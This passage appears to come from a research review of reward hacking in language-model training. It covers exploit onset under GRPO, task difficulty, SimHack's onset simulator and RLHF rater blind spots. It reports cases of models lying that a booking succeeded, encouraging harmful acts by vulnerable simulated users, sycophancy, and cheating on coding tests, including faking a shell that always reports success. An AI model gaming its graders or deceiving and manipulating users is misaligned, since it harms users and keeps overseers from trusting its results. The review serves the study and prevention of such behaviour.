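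| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Step at which "silver" reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The company's explanation is that the two scores compete to shape the updates. If all the responses in a group fail the visible task, or all pass, only the hidden word distinguishes them. GRPO would make this effect especially strong because it divides by the spread of scores within the group. When the word is the only source of spread, its weight $w$ cancels out, so a tiny bonus produces the same advantage as a large one.

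The evidence is stronger for tasks out of reach than for saturated tasks. The onsets in the two setups with gradually improving scores are 19 steps apart. The onset for the nine-check average is only 7 to 11 steps later than in the two setups that were saturated from the start. With one onset step per setup, a gap that small could easily be chance.

A developer can accidentally make a task too hard. When Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which also ruled out "silver", the model learned to use "silver" more readily. According to the company, the rule made the visible score harder to improve, so the hidden reward was the easiest one left to pursue.

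Telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours also backfired. It reached the halfway point at step 41 with the instruction and step 64 without it. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the steps were 53 and 66. Mentioning metals may have made the model more likely to write "silver".

### Why hard prompts favour exploits

To test the effect of difficulty, Lyu and colleagues gave their untrained policy eight tries at each mathematics problem. They classed problems it solved once or twice as hard and those it solved five to seven times as easy. They then trained 12 pairs of runs. The runs in each pair had the same judge, starting policy and random seed, and differed only in whether they used the hard or the easy problems.

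In seven pairs, exploitation began on the hard problems only, with onset again defined as a sustained rise of at least 5 percentage points. In the other five, it began on neither set. If difficulty made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time.

Early in training, the judges accepted an average of 14.7% of exploits on both the easy and the hard problems, so they were not more lenient on the hard ones. Some exploits did not spread on the easy problems despite exposures of up to 9.4 rewarded uses per step, while an exposure of 1.92 was sometimes enough on the hard problems, so rarity does not always explain the difference either.

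The difference comes from the other rollouts in the group. An accepted exploit gained more on hard problems, where most of its group failed, and a rejected one lost more on easy problems because it fell further below the group's average.

The effect is clear for an exploit that the judge accepts 61% of the time. The figures below use typical acceptance rates from these runs and assume a fixed group average.

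| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all outputs accepted | 21% | 64% |
| Advantage when the exploit is accepted | +1.81 | +0.70 |
| Advantage when the exploit is rejected | −0.48 | −1.25 |
| Average advantage of the exploit | +0.92 | −0.06 |

Training would quickly make this exploit more common on hard problems and slightly less common on easy ones. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards explains only part of this difference. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without that division, an accepted exploit would still get an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

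Their two problem sets also came from different sources, and they did not repeat the training with problems from a single source. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a similar effect in programming. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that tests its code. The starting model solved 20% of the problems in their hard dataset and 49% in their easy one. They ran each setup with ten random seeds and counted a run as hacking once exploits outnumbered correct answers.

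Without monitoring, hacking emerged in every run on the hard dataset and in 60% of runs on the easy one, where it also began about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether they had needed more time, but the hacking rate on test problems changed little.

Harder tasks can also make a model more likely to hack without any training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models hacked more often as games such as Wordle became harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit on standard tasks but did so on 1.2% of harder versions with the same exploits available. In reinforcement learning, hard prompts could therefore produce more exploits for the evaluator to reward, as well as increasing the effect of each reward.

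The two easier datasets delayed or prevented hacking, while Prime Intellect found that a task the model has already mastered can speed it up. The type of exploit probably explains the difference. A policy that can usually get the same reward by solving the task gains little from outputting a lone "{", but a policy that has mastered everything else can still gain the bonus for "silver". If so, easier prompts would help against exploits that replace solving the task, but not against flattery or an invented reference in an otherwise good answer.

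### The same policy under different training recipes

*SimHack* has the largest collection of onset measurements, covering 325 runs and more than 19.3 million rollouts. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. In 305 runs, the model could write its own version of the test function, much as in the study by Wong and colleagues. In the other 20, it could pass by hard-coding answers to the examples in the prompt.

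Onset in this study is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. For the test-function loophole, the count includes failed attempts, as well as correct programs whose test function is too weak to be a real check. If a run never reaches this level, the researchers record its last step as the onset.

In the paper, "recipe" means the starting policy together with the prompts, their order and the training settings. A higher starting rate of hacking did not always lead to an earlier onset. The onset also varied with the learning rate, the number of rollouts per prompt and the order of the prompts.

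#### More rollouts per prompt

Increasing the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to as many as 64 could bring onset forward. The researchers suggest that more samples make the policy more likely to produce a rare hack early on. The larger group could also contribute by raising the advantage of a lone success, from about 3.8 among 16 rollouts to about 7.9 among 64. Even after averaging over the larger group, the expected push per step toward a very rare exploit roughly doubles.

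The experiment can't separate these two causes because every step had 16 prompts, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt also raised the total from 256 to 1,024 samples per step. To separate them, researchers could hold the total at 1,024 and compare 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each against 16 prompts with 64 each. The effect on onset may also look different when measured in samples rather than steps. If the larger groups moved onset from step 100 to step 50, for example, the policy would have produced twice as many samples by onset.

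#### Easy problems first

Developers often start training with easy problems and move on to harder ones. In *SimHack*, onset came earlier with this order than with many of the alternatives. *SimHack* suggests that this is because the order concentrates hard problems late in training, when correct programs are rare and compete only weakly with any hack the policy has discovered.

This is consistent with the results on difficulty. Wong and colleagues delayed hacking by changing which problems were in the dataset, so easier problems were available throughout training. Putting the easy problems first keeps the overall mix the same but leaves none for the later stages. Starting with easy problems also does not guarantee that the policy will lose its exploits before it reaches the hard ones.

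### Simulating a run before training it

The researchers built a simulator, also called SimHack, to predict the onset of a recipe without running it. It contains no language model. For each prompt, it tracks the probability that a response is correct, a hack or anything else, and it learns from real runs how these probabilities change. A simulation works as follows.

1. The researchers sample the starting policy many times on every prompt and estimate the three probabilities. For the test-function loophole, they took 1,024 samples on each of 992 problems.
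2. The simulator converts these probabilities to log-odds relative to the "anything else" category. For prompt $i$, let $h_i$ be the starting log-odds of a hack and $c_i$ those of a correct answer. Training adds offsets $\delta_i^h$ and $\delta_i^c$, which start at zero, so the current probability of a hack is

$$P_i(\text{hack}) = \frac{e^{h_i+\delta_i^h}}{1+e^{h_i+\delta_i^h}+e^{c_i+\delta_i^c}}.$$

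3. At each step, the simulator takes the prompts that the recipe schedules and randomly draws a label for each rollout from the prompt's current probabilities. If a hack is rare, most simulated batches contain none, as in real training.
4. It gives each labelled rollout an advantage, as GRPO does.
5. It combines these advantages into an update for every prompt, including prompts that were not in the batch. The update has the form $g = A\delta + b$, calculated separately for each prompt and behaviour. The term $b$ adds a new push toward or away from a behaviour, while $A$ strengthens or weakens the changes that earlier steps have made.
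6. It smooths the update over recent steps, scales it by the recipe's learning rate and adds it to the offsets. It then returns to step 3 until the run ends.

Suppose the starting policy solves a problem 20% of the time and hacks it 0.1% of the time. The log-odds of a hack start at about −6.7. If the odds of a correct answer don't change, the offset has to reach 6.9 before half of the responses to this prompt are hacks. At the start, a group of 16 responses has only a 1.6% chance of containing a hack, so early progress depends mainly on other prompts.

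$A$ and $b$ determine how far learning spreads from one prompt to another. Estimating a separate effect for every pair among 992 prompts would require far too much data, so the simulator learns two short lists of numbers. One describes how strongly a hack or correct answer on each prompt affects other prompts, and the other describes how strongly each prompt responds. The researchers choose the numbers that make the labels observed in real runs most likely. Because chance affects when the first hacks appear, they run the simulation many times and obtain a range of onset steps.

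#### How well the predictions worked

For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. They used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model, simulating each recipe 100 times. The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings of the recipes was 0.85.

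For comparison, the researchers used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of five others. The average error was 23.5%, about twice the simulator's. The onset therefore varies a good deal by chance between runs of the same recipe, so a single run per setup is weak evidence about timing.

One of the eight recipes used a lower learning rate, and both methods predicted its onset with zero error. This is probably because no run reached onset and the researchers recorded the final step each time. Without this recipe, the average errors would be about 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the real runs.

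The researchers also used the simulator to choose better prompt orders. They designed several by hand and trained the model on four that had promising predictions. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders, so the model trained for nearly twice as many steps before half of its responses were hacks. Before onset, its rate of correct, hack-free programs was also 4.7% higher in relative terms.

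The four ordinary orders were random, easiest first, most hack-prone first and most hack-prone last. Their average includes the easiest-first order, where onset came early, so the improvement over a random order alone could be smaller.

The method's starting estimates alone took about a million responses, while an average training run in the collection had about 59,000 rollouts. The simulator also needs earlier runs on the same problems in which someone has already identified the hacks. It can help a developer train longer in an environment with a known loophole, but it can't predict an exploit that nobody has labelled.

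### Ranking exploits and comparing runs

Lyu and colleagues found that starting exposure predicts which exploit comes first, while *SimHack* found that the starting hacking rate does not determine when hacking takes over. These findings are compatible because all exploits within a run share the same learning rate, prompts and group size, which can speed up or slow down the whole run without changing which exploit is rewarded fastest. These settings differ between runs, so a run with faster learning can reach onset before a slower one that started with a higher hacking rate.

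Onset depends heavily on the training recipe. In Prime Intellect's forest stories, "copper" started with an exposure of about 0.4 rewarded uses per step. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their own runs would put its onset, defined as a rise of 5 percentage points, near step 720. But "copper" reached 50% of stories at step 45, so its onset came even earlier. One likely reason for the difference is that Prime Intellect used a learning rate 100 times higher.

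The two studies also count different things at the start. Exposure includes the chance that the evaluator accepts each exploit, while the hacking rate in *SimHack* includes attempts that may earn no reward and combines hacks that spread easily with hacks that don't. In the runs with visible examples, many early programs that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong answers. Programs with deliberately hard-coded answers were much rarer at first but eventually dominated training.

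The simulator's ranking of prompts supports this explanation. It ranked prompts by how much a rewarded hack on each would increase hacking on the others, and example responses to the top three contained hard-coded answers or similar shortcuts. One program returned the right number for three particular grid sizes and zero for all others. A policy that can hard-code answers for one problem can do so for almost any other, whereas a mistaken algorithm that happens to pass the examples is hard to reuse. A starting rate that combines the two will overstate the risk from mistakes and understate the risk from hard-coding.

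Exposure is therefore most useful to a developer for deciding which exploit to fix first under a given recipe. The developer needs pilot runs, or a simulation based on them, to estimate how long a recipe can safely run or to compare it with another.

### Whether better exploration finds exploits sooner

Developers want policies to explore more because exploration can uncover correct solutions that the policies rarely sample. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists methods for encouraging exploration, including bonuses for keeping the policy's outputs uncertain, bonuses for novel outputs and extra weight for low-probability correct answers. An evaluator that accepts an exploit scores it as correct, so these methods could also make exploits appear or spread sooner, though no study seems to have measured this.

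Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, describe a method in which this could easily happen. They train one or more "explorer" models with a bonus for unfamiliar responses. They fine-tune a separate student model on the explorers' accepted answers, then train it with reinforcement learning without the bonus. For Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 51.8%, compared with 45.6% for a standard method. With 64 attempts per problem, the figures were 83.0% and 74.6%.

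The explorers receive the bonus only for responses that the checker accepts, because rewarding all unfamiliar responses made training unstable. If the checker has blind spots, an unusual exploit would earn both the ordinary reward and the bonus. The method keeps only the shortest accepted response to each problem for the student. Many known exploits, such as a lone "{", are far shorter than a real solution, so the method would choose them first if they passed the filter. Up to 500 responses go to the student in each round, so six exploits would match the 1.2% share of hacks that led several models to hack in Countdown-Code.

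Punjwani and Goldblum used a mathematics checker and filtered out responses without a correct final answer, so their results give no evidence that this happened. They found that the bonus typically made the explorers' reasoning support their final answers less well, though the effect was mild by the last round. That could make it harder to tell a real solution from an exploit, but it doesn't show when exploits begin.

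The simplest way to make a policy explore more is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes its outputs more random. Khalifa and colleagues varied the temperature only in models that had already learned to hack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely token and 85.0% at a temperature of 1. These rates measure how consistently a trained model repeats its exploit. A higher temperature could instead make hacking more frequent while the exploit is still rare.

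Better exploration could also delay hacking. If it helps a policy find honest solutions to hard problems, more of the samples in each group pass honestly, and an accepted exploit is reinforced less. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by training copies of the same policy with and without a novelty bonus in the programming environment that Wong and colleagues used. They would need about ten seeds for each version because onset varies so much by chance, and would have to record both when the policy starts to hack and how often it solves problems honestly.

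## Why human raters' blind spots are harder to find than a program's

A test suite can grade every program a policy writes, but people can rate only a small share of a policy's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on those ratings grades the rest. To exploit a rater's blind spot, a policy therefore usually needs the exploit to appear among the outputs that people rate, so that the reward model can learn to score it highly, and then has to produce it again while training against that reward model.

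In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used human judgments to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the agent to maximize the model's scores, while the contractors kept judging new clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and DeepMind (2017) put the share at around 0.1%. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgments and about 70 hours of experience.

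The reward model gives each output $y$ a score $r(y)$. In its basic form, the method assumes that the chance of a rater preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. If no compared output uses an exploit, the exploit's score has no effect on that likelihood. The data then contain no direct evidence of the raters' error, and the reward model can reproduce it only by generalizing from other outputs.

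### Half an exploit in 50,000 ratings

Suppose a developer pays people to rate 50,000 research answers from a policy that invents a reference in one answer out of 100,000. The expected number of invented references among the rated answers is

$$50{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 0.5.$$

If one in every 100,000 of a policy's answers exploits a blind spot and human raters grade 50,000 answers, there is about a 61% chance that they see no such answer. The developer would need about 300,000 rated answers for a 95% chance of including at least one. If an automatic evaluator graded 5 million rollouts from the same policy, about 50 of them would contain such an answer.

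Fifty thousand ratings is a realistic size for a research dataset. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model on 8,525 rated answers and another on 38,716 comparisons, or about 77,000 outputs. Many reinforcement learning runs use no more rollouts than this, but a program can easily grade another million. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text. At that rate, 50,000 ratings take 2,500 hours and 5 million take 250,000 hours.

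The policy must then invent a reference again during reinforcement learning. If it is still as likely to do so as before, a run of 76,800 rollouts has a 54% chance of including an invented reference. If the reward model could learn the error only from a rated example, the chance that one appears both among the rated examples and in the run would be about 21%, and a single example at each stage would probably not be enough to make the policy invent references habitually. In a run of 5 million rollouts, the policy would almost certainly invent references, so the small number of ratings would be the main limit.

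These figures assume that the developer samples the rated answers at random from the policy. Christiano and colleagues instead trained several reward models and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This could bring rare outputs to the raters sooner, although they called the method crude and found that it sometimes hurt performance. The rated answers can also come from other models. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. If another model often invents references, the reward model can learn the raters' error from its answers before the policy has invented any.

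### Errors that a reward model inherits without an example

Comparisons between honest answers are enough to teach the reward model the imagined rater's preference for sources that look believable. The reward model cannot open references either, so it will give a well-made fake about the same score as a real source. The policy can then skip the first discovery, and the calculation of 0.5 rated exploits greatly overstates how well rarity protects the developer.

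The reward model is less likely to learn other errors. Suppose the same rater would approve almost any answer that came with a forged note from a librarian claiming to have checked the sources. If none of the rated answers includes such a note, the comparisons contain no evidence of its effect on the rater. The reward model might score an answer with the note highly because the note resembles other signs of care that raters liked, or poorly because the note looks out of place.

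Generalization can also give the reward model errors that the raters don't share. A careful rater who opened every reference would reject the fake ones, but a reward model that receives only text might still accept them. The policy would then be exploiting the reward model's error, even though the same output would fool a careless rater. Showing the output to the raters reveals whether they share the error.

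| | Reward model scores the exploit highly | Reward model scores it poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Raters would accept it | Training can reinforce it, and further ratings support it | The raters' error has no effect on the policy yet |
| Raters would reject it | Training can reinforce it until further ratings correct the score | Training discourages it |

Wen and colleagues argue that fooling the reward model is easier than fooling people, because the policy trains directly against the reward model's scores. They also consider fooling the reward model less harmful, because people who recognize bad outputs can reject them. A policy misleads people only if what it learns from the reward model also works on them.

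### What repeated rounds of rating change

Developers often collect new ratings after a period of training, fit a new reward model and train the policy again, so the answers the policy learns to give in one round affect what the next reward model learns. If the first round of training raised the rate of invented references from one in 100,000 answers to one in 1,000, the next 50,000 rated answers would contain about 50. Raters who open references would mark these answers down, and the new reward model could learn to do the same, at least for fakes with recognizable features. Raters who never open references would approve the answers, which would give the new reward model direct evidence in favour of inventing references.

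Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four such rounds on a language model with 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, choosing between pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions per round, and much smaller reward models learned from its choices. The language model tended to exploit the small models' errors less with each round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some exploitation remained after the fourth. Combining the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the other ways of handling the data.

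In this experiment, the simulated rater's judgment also defines which outputs are good. If the rater had a blind spot, exploiting it would count as better performance, and a more accurate reward model would reproduce the blind spot more faithfully. The results therefore support repeated rating as a way to correct the reward model's errors, but not the raters' errors.

Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the original policy was robust, while runs from other starting points often failed to recover from early exploitation. Restarting would return the rate of invented references to one in 100,000, so the policy would have to rediscover them. But if the raters had already approved 50 invented references in an earlier round, the reward model would reward the first one the policy produced.

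### Noise and shared mistakes

Human ratings contain random mistakes as well as blind spots. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time. If raters compared 50,000 outputs in 25,000 pairs, they would choose at random in 2,500 comparisons and favour the worse output in about 1,250 of those. A single comparison in which an output with an invented reference wins would be hard to distinguish from these mistakes.

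Random mistakes have no common pattern, so a reward model can average them out if it has enough data, but it may not have enough on a rare exploit. If raters prefer the exploit to the alternative 60% of the time, it takes about 100 comparisons to distinguish this preference from a coin toss with 95% confidence. If the exploit appears in one output in 100,000, the developer would need 10 million rated outputs to get those 100 comparisons. Noise therefore makes rare exploits harder for the reward model to learn, except where it can combine them with more common outputs that raters prefer for the same reason.

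Disagreement between raters also offers some protection if their mistakes differ, but figures from Wen and colleagues suggest that many do not. When people judged whether programs were correct, two people's judgments had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with actual correctness. If their mistakes had been independent, their judgments would have been correlated only because both tracked correctness, and the correlation would have been about $0.49^2$, or 0.24, well below the observed 0.63. In a pilot study, the raters had relied heavily on simple tests they wrote themselves, an average of 2.4 per program, so they probably missed many of the same bugs.

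Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually has no information about which paid annotator will grade it. It can benefit only from tricks that work on annotators on average, so an error only one annotator makes is hard to exploit. A chatbot trained on feedback from its own users has more information, because a conversation can reveal who the user is.

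### What policies were already doing in the known cases

In the oldest well-known case, from the 2017 work on clips, OpenAI and DeepMind were training a simulated robot to grasp objects, and it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. OpenAI says the policy tricked the evaluators, so it exploited people as well as the reward model. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting ratings throughout training kept agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, but more ratings from the same camera angle could not have corrected this error.

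OpenAI did not report how often the hand took this position early in training. The agent began by acting randomly, so the position was probably rare at first. But moving the hand closer to the object would also have looked like progress, so the raters could have rewarded many small steps toward the position before the agent ever reached it.

#### More convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested people on two tasks. In question answering, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it against two reward models, one specific to the task and one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In programming, they used no reward model and gave a program full reward if it passed the two simplest tests. They then compared how often people accepted the models' wrong outputs before and after training.

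| Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Actual correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. These are measurements before and after training, so they contain no onset step.

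The policy had little to discover, at least for the question-answering task, because the starting model already fabricated evidence for its answers and people already accepted over 40% of its wrong ones. Training improved this existing exploit by making the fabrications more relevant and the arguments more consistent.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that in the question-answering experiments the reward models never received the passages, and the policy received only the beginning of each one. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The policy was therefore mostly guessing, and the reward model graded its arguments without the source text, like the rater who never opens references.

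Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages and switching the policy to Llama 3.1 with chain-of-thought prompting. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. So the missing text explains why the policy could not learn to answer, but may not be the only cause of the original hacking.

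The critics did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that shortening inputs is common in training software and that they withheld the passages to represent raters who lack the time to check long sources. That is a reasonable model of a hurried rater, but a policy that can't see the relevant text has no honest way to do better. The question-answering results show that people can be misled by what a policy learns under those conditions, though they are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF leads to the same behavior.

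The programming result is more reliable. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. However, a program supplied the reward in that experiment, so the policy never had to find the human evaluators' errors through a limited set of ratings.

#### Users who can be manipulated

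Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their method updates the policy directly on rated conversations, without a reward model, so an exploit has to be discovered only once. Language models played the users, so ratings were as easy to collect as those of any automatic evaluator.

In one setting, the policy tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The policy learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded encouragement. The researchers report that harmful behaviour emerged "within just a few iterations", but they don't define how much of it counts as onset.

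Agreement with users' political views was already common before training and then became more extreme. In the other settings, the starting model's behavior was almost entirely acceptable, though it sometimes gave harmful advice. The model explored only through random sampling, and the researchers were surprised by how fast it learned. They suggest that the method was good at detecting how small changes to acceptable answers could raise the reward.

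In the therapy setting, the policy also learned to target the simulated users who would reward harmful encouragement, even when they were only 2% of the total, and to behave appropriately with the rest. Opportunities to earn this reward were then 50 times rarer than when every user offered one. The descriptions the policy received made the vulnerable users fairly easy to recognize, because they hinted that those users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also emerged in versions without that hint.

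Williams and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the policy began to talk users out of booking instead. Like a patch against one exploit, the filter left a second way to avoid the bad rating, which the policy could find through ordinary sampling. The study's main limitation is that no real users took part.

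#### GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

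OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, but its release checks did not include a test for it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

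OpenAI has not published the rate of sycophancy before the update. But if another reward had been keeping sycophancy down, the policy must have been producing it often enough for that reward to discourage it. In that case, the update only had to change the balance between rewards. The trial could not correct the error because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward.

### Flattery and elaborate deception

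Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically why common flaws respond so readily to biased ratings. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's outputs that agree with a user's false belief, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the drift penalty. At the optimum for a given reward model, this share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over outputs that agree, $m_0$ is the average over the others, and $Z$ is the average over all outputs. Agreement increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the change small if the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs.

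Suppose $m_1$ is 2.7 times $m_0$. If the starting model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, the optimum raises this to 54%. If it agrees once in 100,000 answers, the optimum raises this only to about once in 37,000, a change that would be almost impossible to notice.

A large enough reward can overcome this limit, and Shapira and colleagues note that a few rare outputs with extremely high scores can dominate $m_1$. Because the formula describes only the optimum, it leaves out the search and understates how hard rare exploits are to learn. The search hardly matters for common exploits. The researchers found reward models that favoured agreement on a substantial share of prompts, and the policy's behaviour shifted in every configuration they tested.

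Elaborate deception is rarer at the start of training because a single answer has to get several parts right. Suppose a convincing fabrication needs an author, a title, a journal, a quotation and a statistic that all fit together, and the policy has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting each part right. The chance of a complete fabrication is then one in 100,000, so 50,000 ratings would include an average of 0.5 complete fabrications.

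But if each convincing part raises the score on its own, training can make the parts common one at a time, and the policy never has to find anything rarer than one in ten. Elaborate deception needs a great deal of exploration only where partial versions don't raise the score. This can happen when raters catch clumsy attempts and score them far below honest answers, as in Steinhardt's example. Training on these early attempts would then move the policy away from the finished version.

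The known cases fit gradual learning better than a single lucky discovery. Flattery and fabricated evidence were already present, the false booking confirmation takes only a sentence, and a hand can move toward an object gradually. None involves a deception that raters would have punished until it was complete. To test whether exploration blocks that kind of deception, researchers could choose an exploit that earns reward only when complete, measure how often the policy produces it in several hundred thousand samples, and then train the policy.

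## Whether planning before answering speeds up discovery

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and the evaluator usually scores only the answer. Many different chains can lead to the same exploit, so the exploit's propensity is a sum over all of them:

$$P(\text{exploit}\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\;P(\text{exploit}\mid x,z),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $z$ is a chain of thought. Each term multiplies the chance that the policy writes a particular chain by the chance that the exploit follows it. A few chains that often lead to the exploit can dominate the sum, even if the policy seldom writes them.

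Suppose a policy that answers directly invents a reference once in a million answers. When it plans first, it considers what the evaluator checks in one chain in 100, and one in 100 of those chains ends in an invented reference. The propensity is then about $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$, since the other chains add almost nothing. With 256 rollouts per step and an evaluator that accepts 60% of invented references, the expected wait for the first reward for an invented reference falls from about 6,500 steps to 65.

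If only one chain in 10,000 included reasoning about the grader, the wait would still be about 3,300 steps. Planning can also make an exploit rarer. A policy might flatter users in 10% of direct answers but only 4% of answers that follow a chain about the question itself, and a few chains about the rater would not bring the rate back to 10%.

### What training reinforces when a policy plans

An update strengthens the whole rollout, so a rewarded exploit makes the chain before it more likely too. Let $c$ be the share of chains that consider the grader and $a$ the share of those that lead to the exploit, so that $p = ca$. If $c$ and $a$ each have their own logit, the calculation used for the two-option model gives

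$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\Delta\,p^2\left[(1-c)^2+(1-a)^2\right].$$

While $c$ and $a$ are small, the bracket is close to 2, so the exploit grows about twice as fast as a one-step exploit with the same propensity. If $c$ and $a$ both start at 1%, the exploit reaches half of all outputs in about 5,200 units of time. A one-step exploit takes about 10,000 units if it starts at one in 10,000, and about a million if it starts at one in a million. In this model, nearly all the benefit of planning comes from the higher starting propensity.

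Planning could help more when different prompts need different exploits. A policy that answers directly has to find each exploit separately, except where learning transfers between them. With planning, the same thought, such as asking what the tests check, can lead to many exploits. If rewards on a few prompts raised the share of plans containing this thought from 1% to 50%, every exploit that depends on it would become 50 times more likely, including those the policy had never produced.

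Something like this may have happened in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, in coding environments that required many different hacks, without telling the models about any of them. In most of the rollouts where it hacked, GPT-OSS first thought about solving the problem, then wrote a sentence such as "but we can cheat" and worked out how. The hacks ranged from printing the expected outputs to replacing the system's command shell with a dummy program that always reported success.

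Writing that it was going to cheat did not make GPT-OSS search thoroughly. In unfamiliar environments, it often tried the first exploit it thought of and stopped, even when that exploit was based on a wrong guess about the reward. Kimi also learned to hack, though the researchers never saw it write that it was going to cheat, so a model doesn't need to write this to learn to hack. Kimi hacked less at the start and learned less successfully, but the two models differ in so many ways that we can learn little about the effect of the thought from comparing them.

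A policy can also draft several answers in its chain of thought and submit the one it expects to score best. Being able to predict the rater then pays off directly. If each draft has a probability $p$ of containing the exploit, the chance that at least one of $k$ drafts contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^k \approx kp.$$

Writing ten drafts and choosing among them would raise an exploit's propensity from one in 10,000 to about one in 1,000, provided the policy always recognized that the rater would prefer the exploit. Choosing at random would leave the propensity unchanged. Comparing drafts can't multiply the propensity by more than the number of drafts, so a policy that almost never drafts an invented reference would still almost never submit one.

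### When planning delays an exploit

Developers train models to reason mainly because it helps the models solve problems, and an exploit has less advantage when ordinary attempts succeed more often. If the evaluator accepts an exploit 60% of the time and planning raises the success rate of ordinary attempts from 20% to 50%, the exploit's advantage falls from 40 percentage points to 10, and it spreads four times more slowly. If planning also made the model a hundred times more likely to try the exploit, that would easily outweigh the slowdown. But it could not make up for an ordinary success rate above 60%, because the exploit would then do worse than ordinary attempts.

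Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, which suggests that this effect could be large, but they did not compare policies with and without reasoning. As with easier prompts, the effect should be weaker for exploits that a policy can add to a good answer.

A policy may also reason about an exploit and reject it, or have learned about one and never reason about it. In Golechha and colleagues' reproduction of Anthropic's experiment, knowledge and reasoning together were not always enough for a model to learn to hack. All four of their models learned to hack when the prompt described three ways to trick the tests. When the models had only read documents about the tricks, both Olmo models still learned to hack, but GPT-OSS 20b and 120b did not, with two random seeds each.

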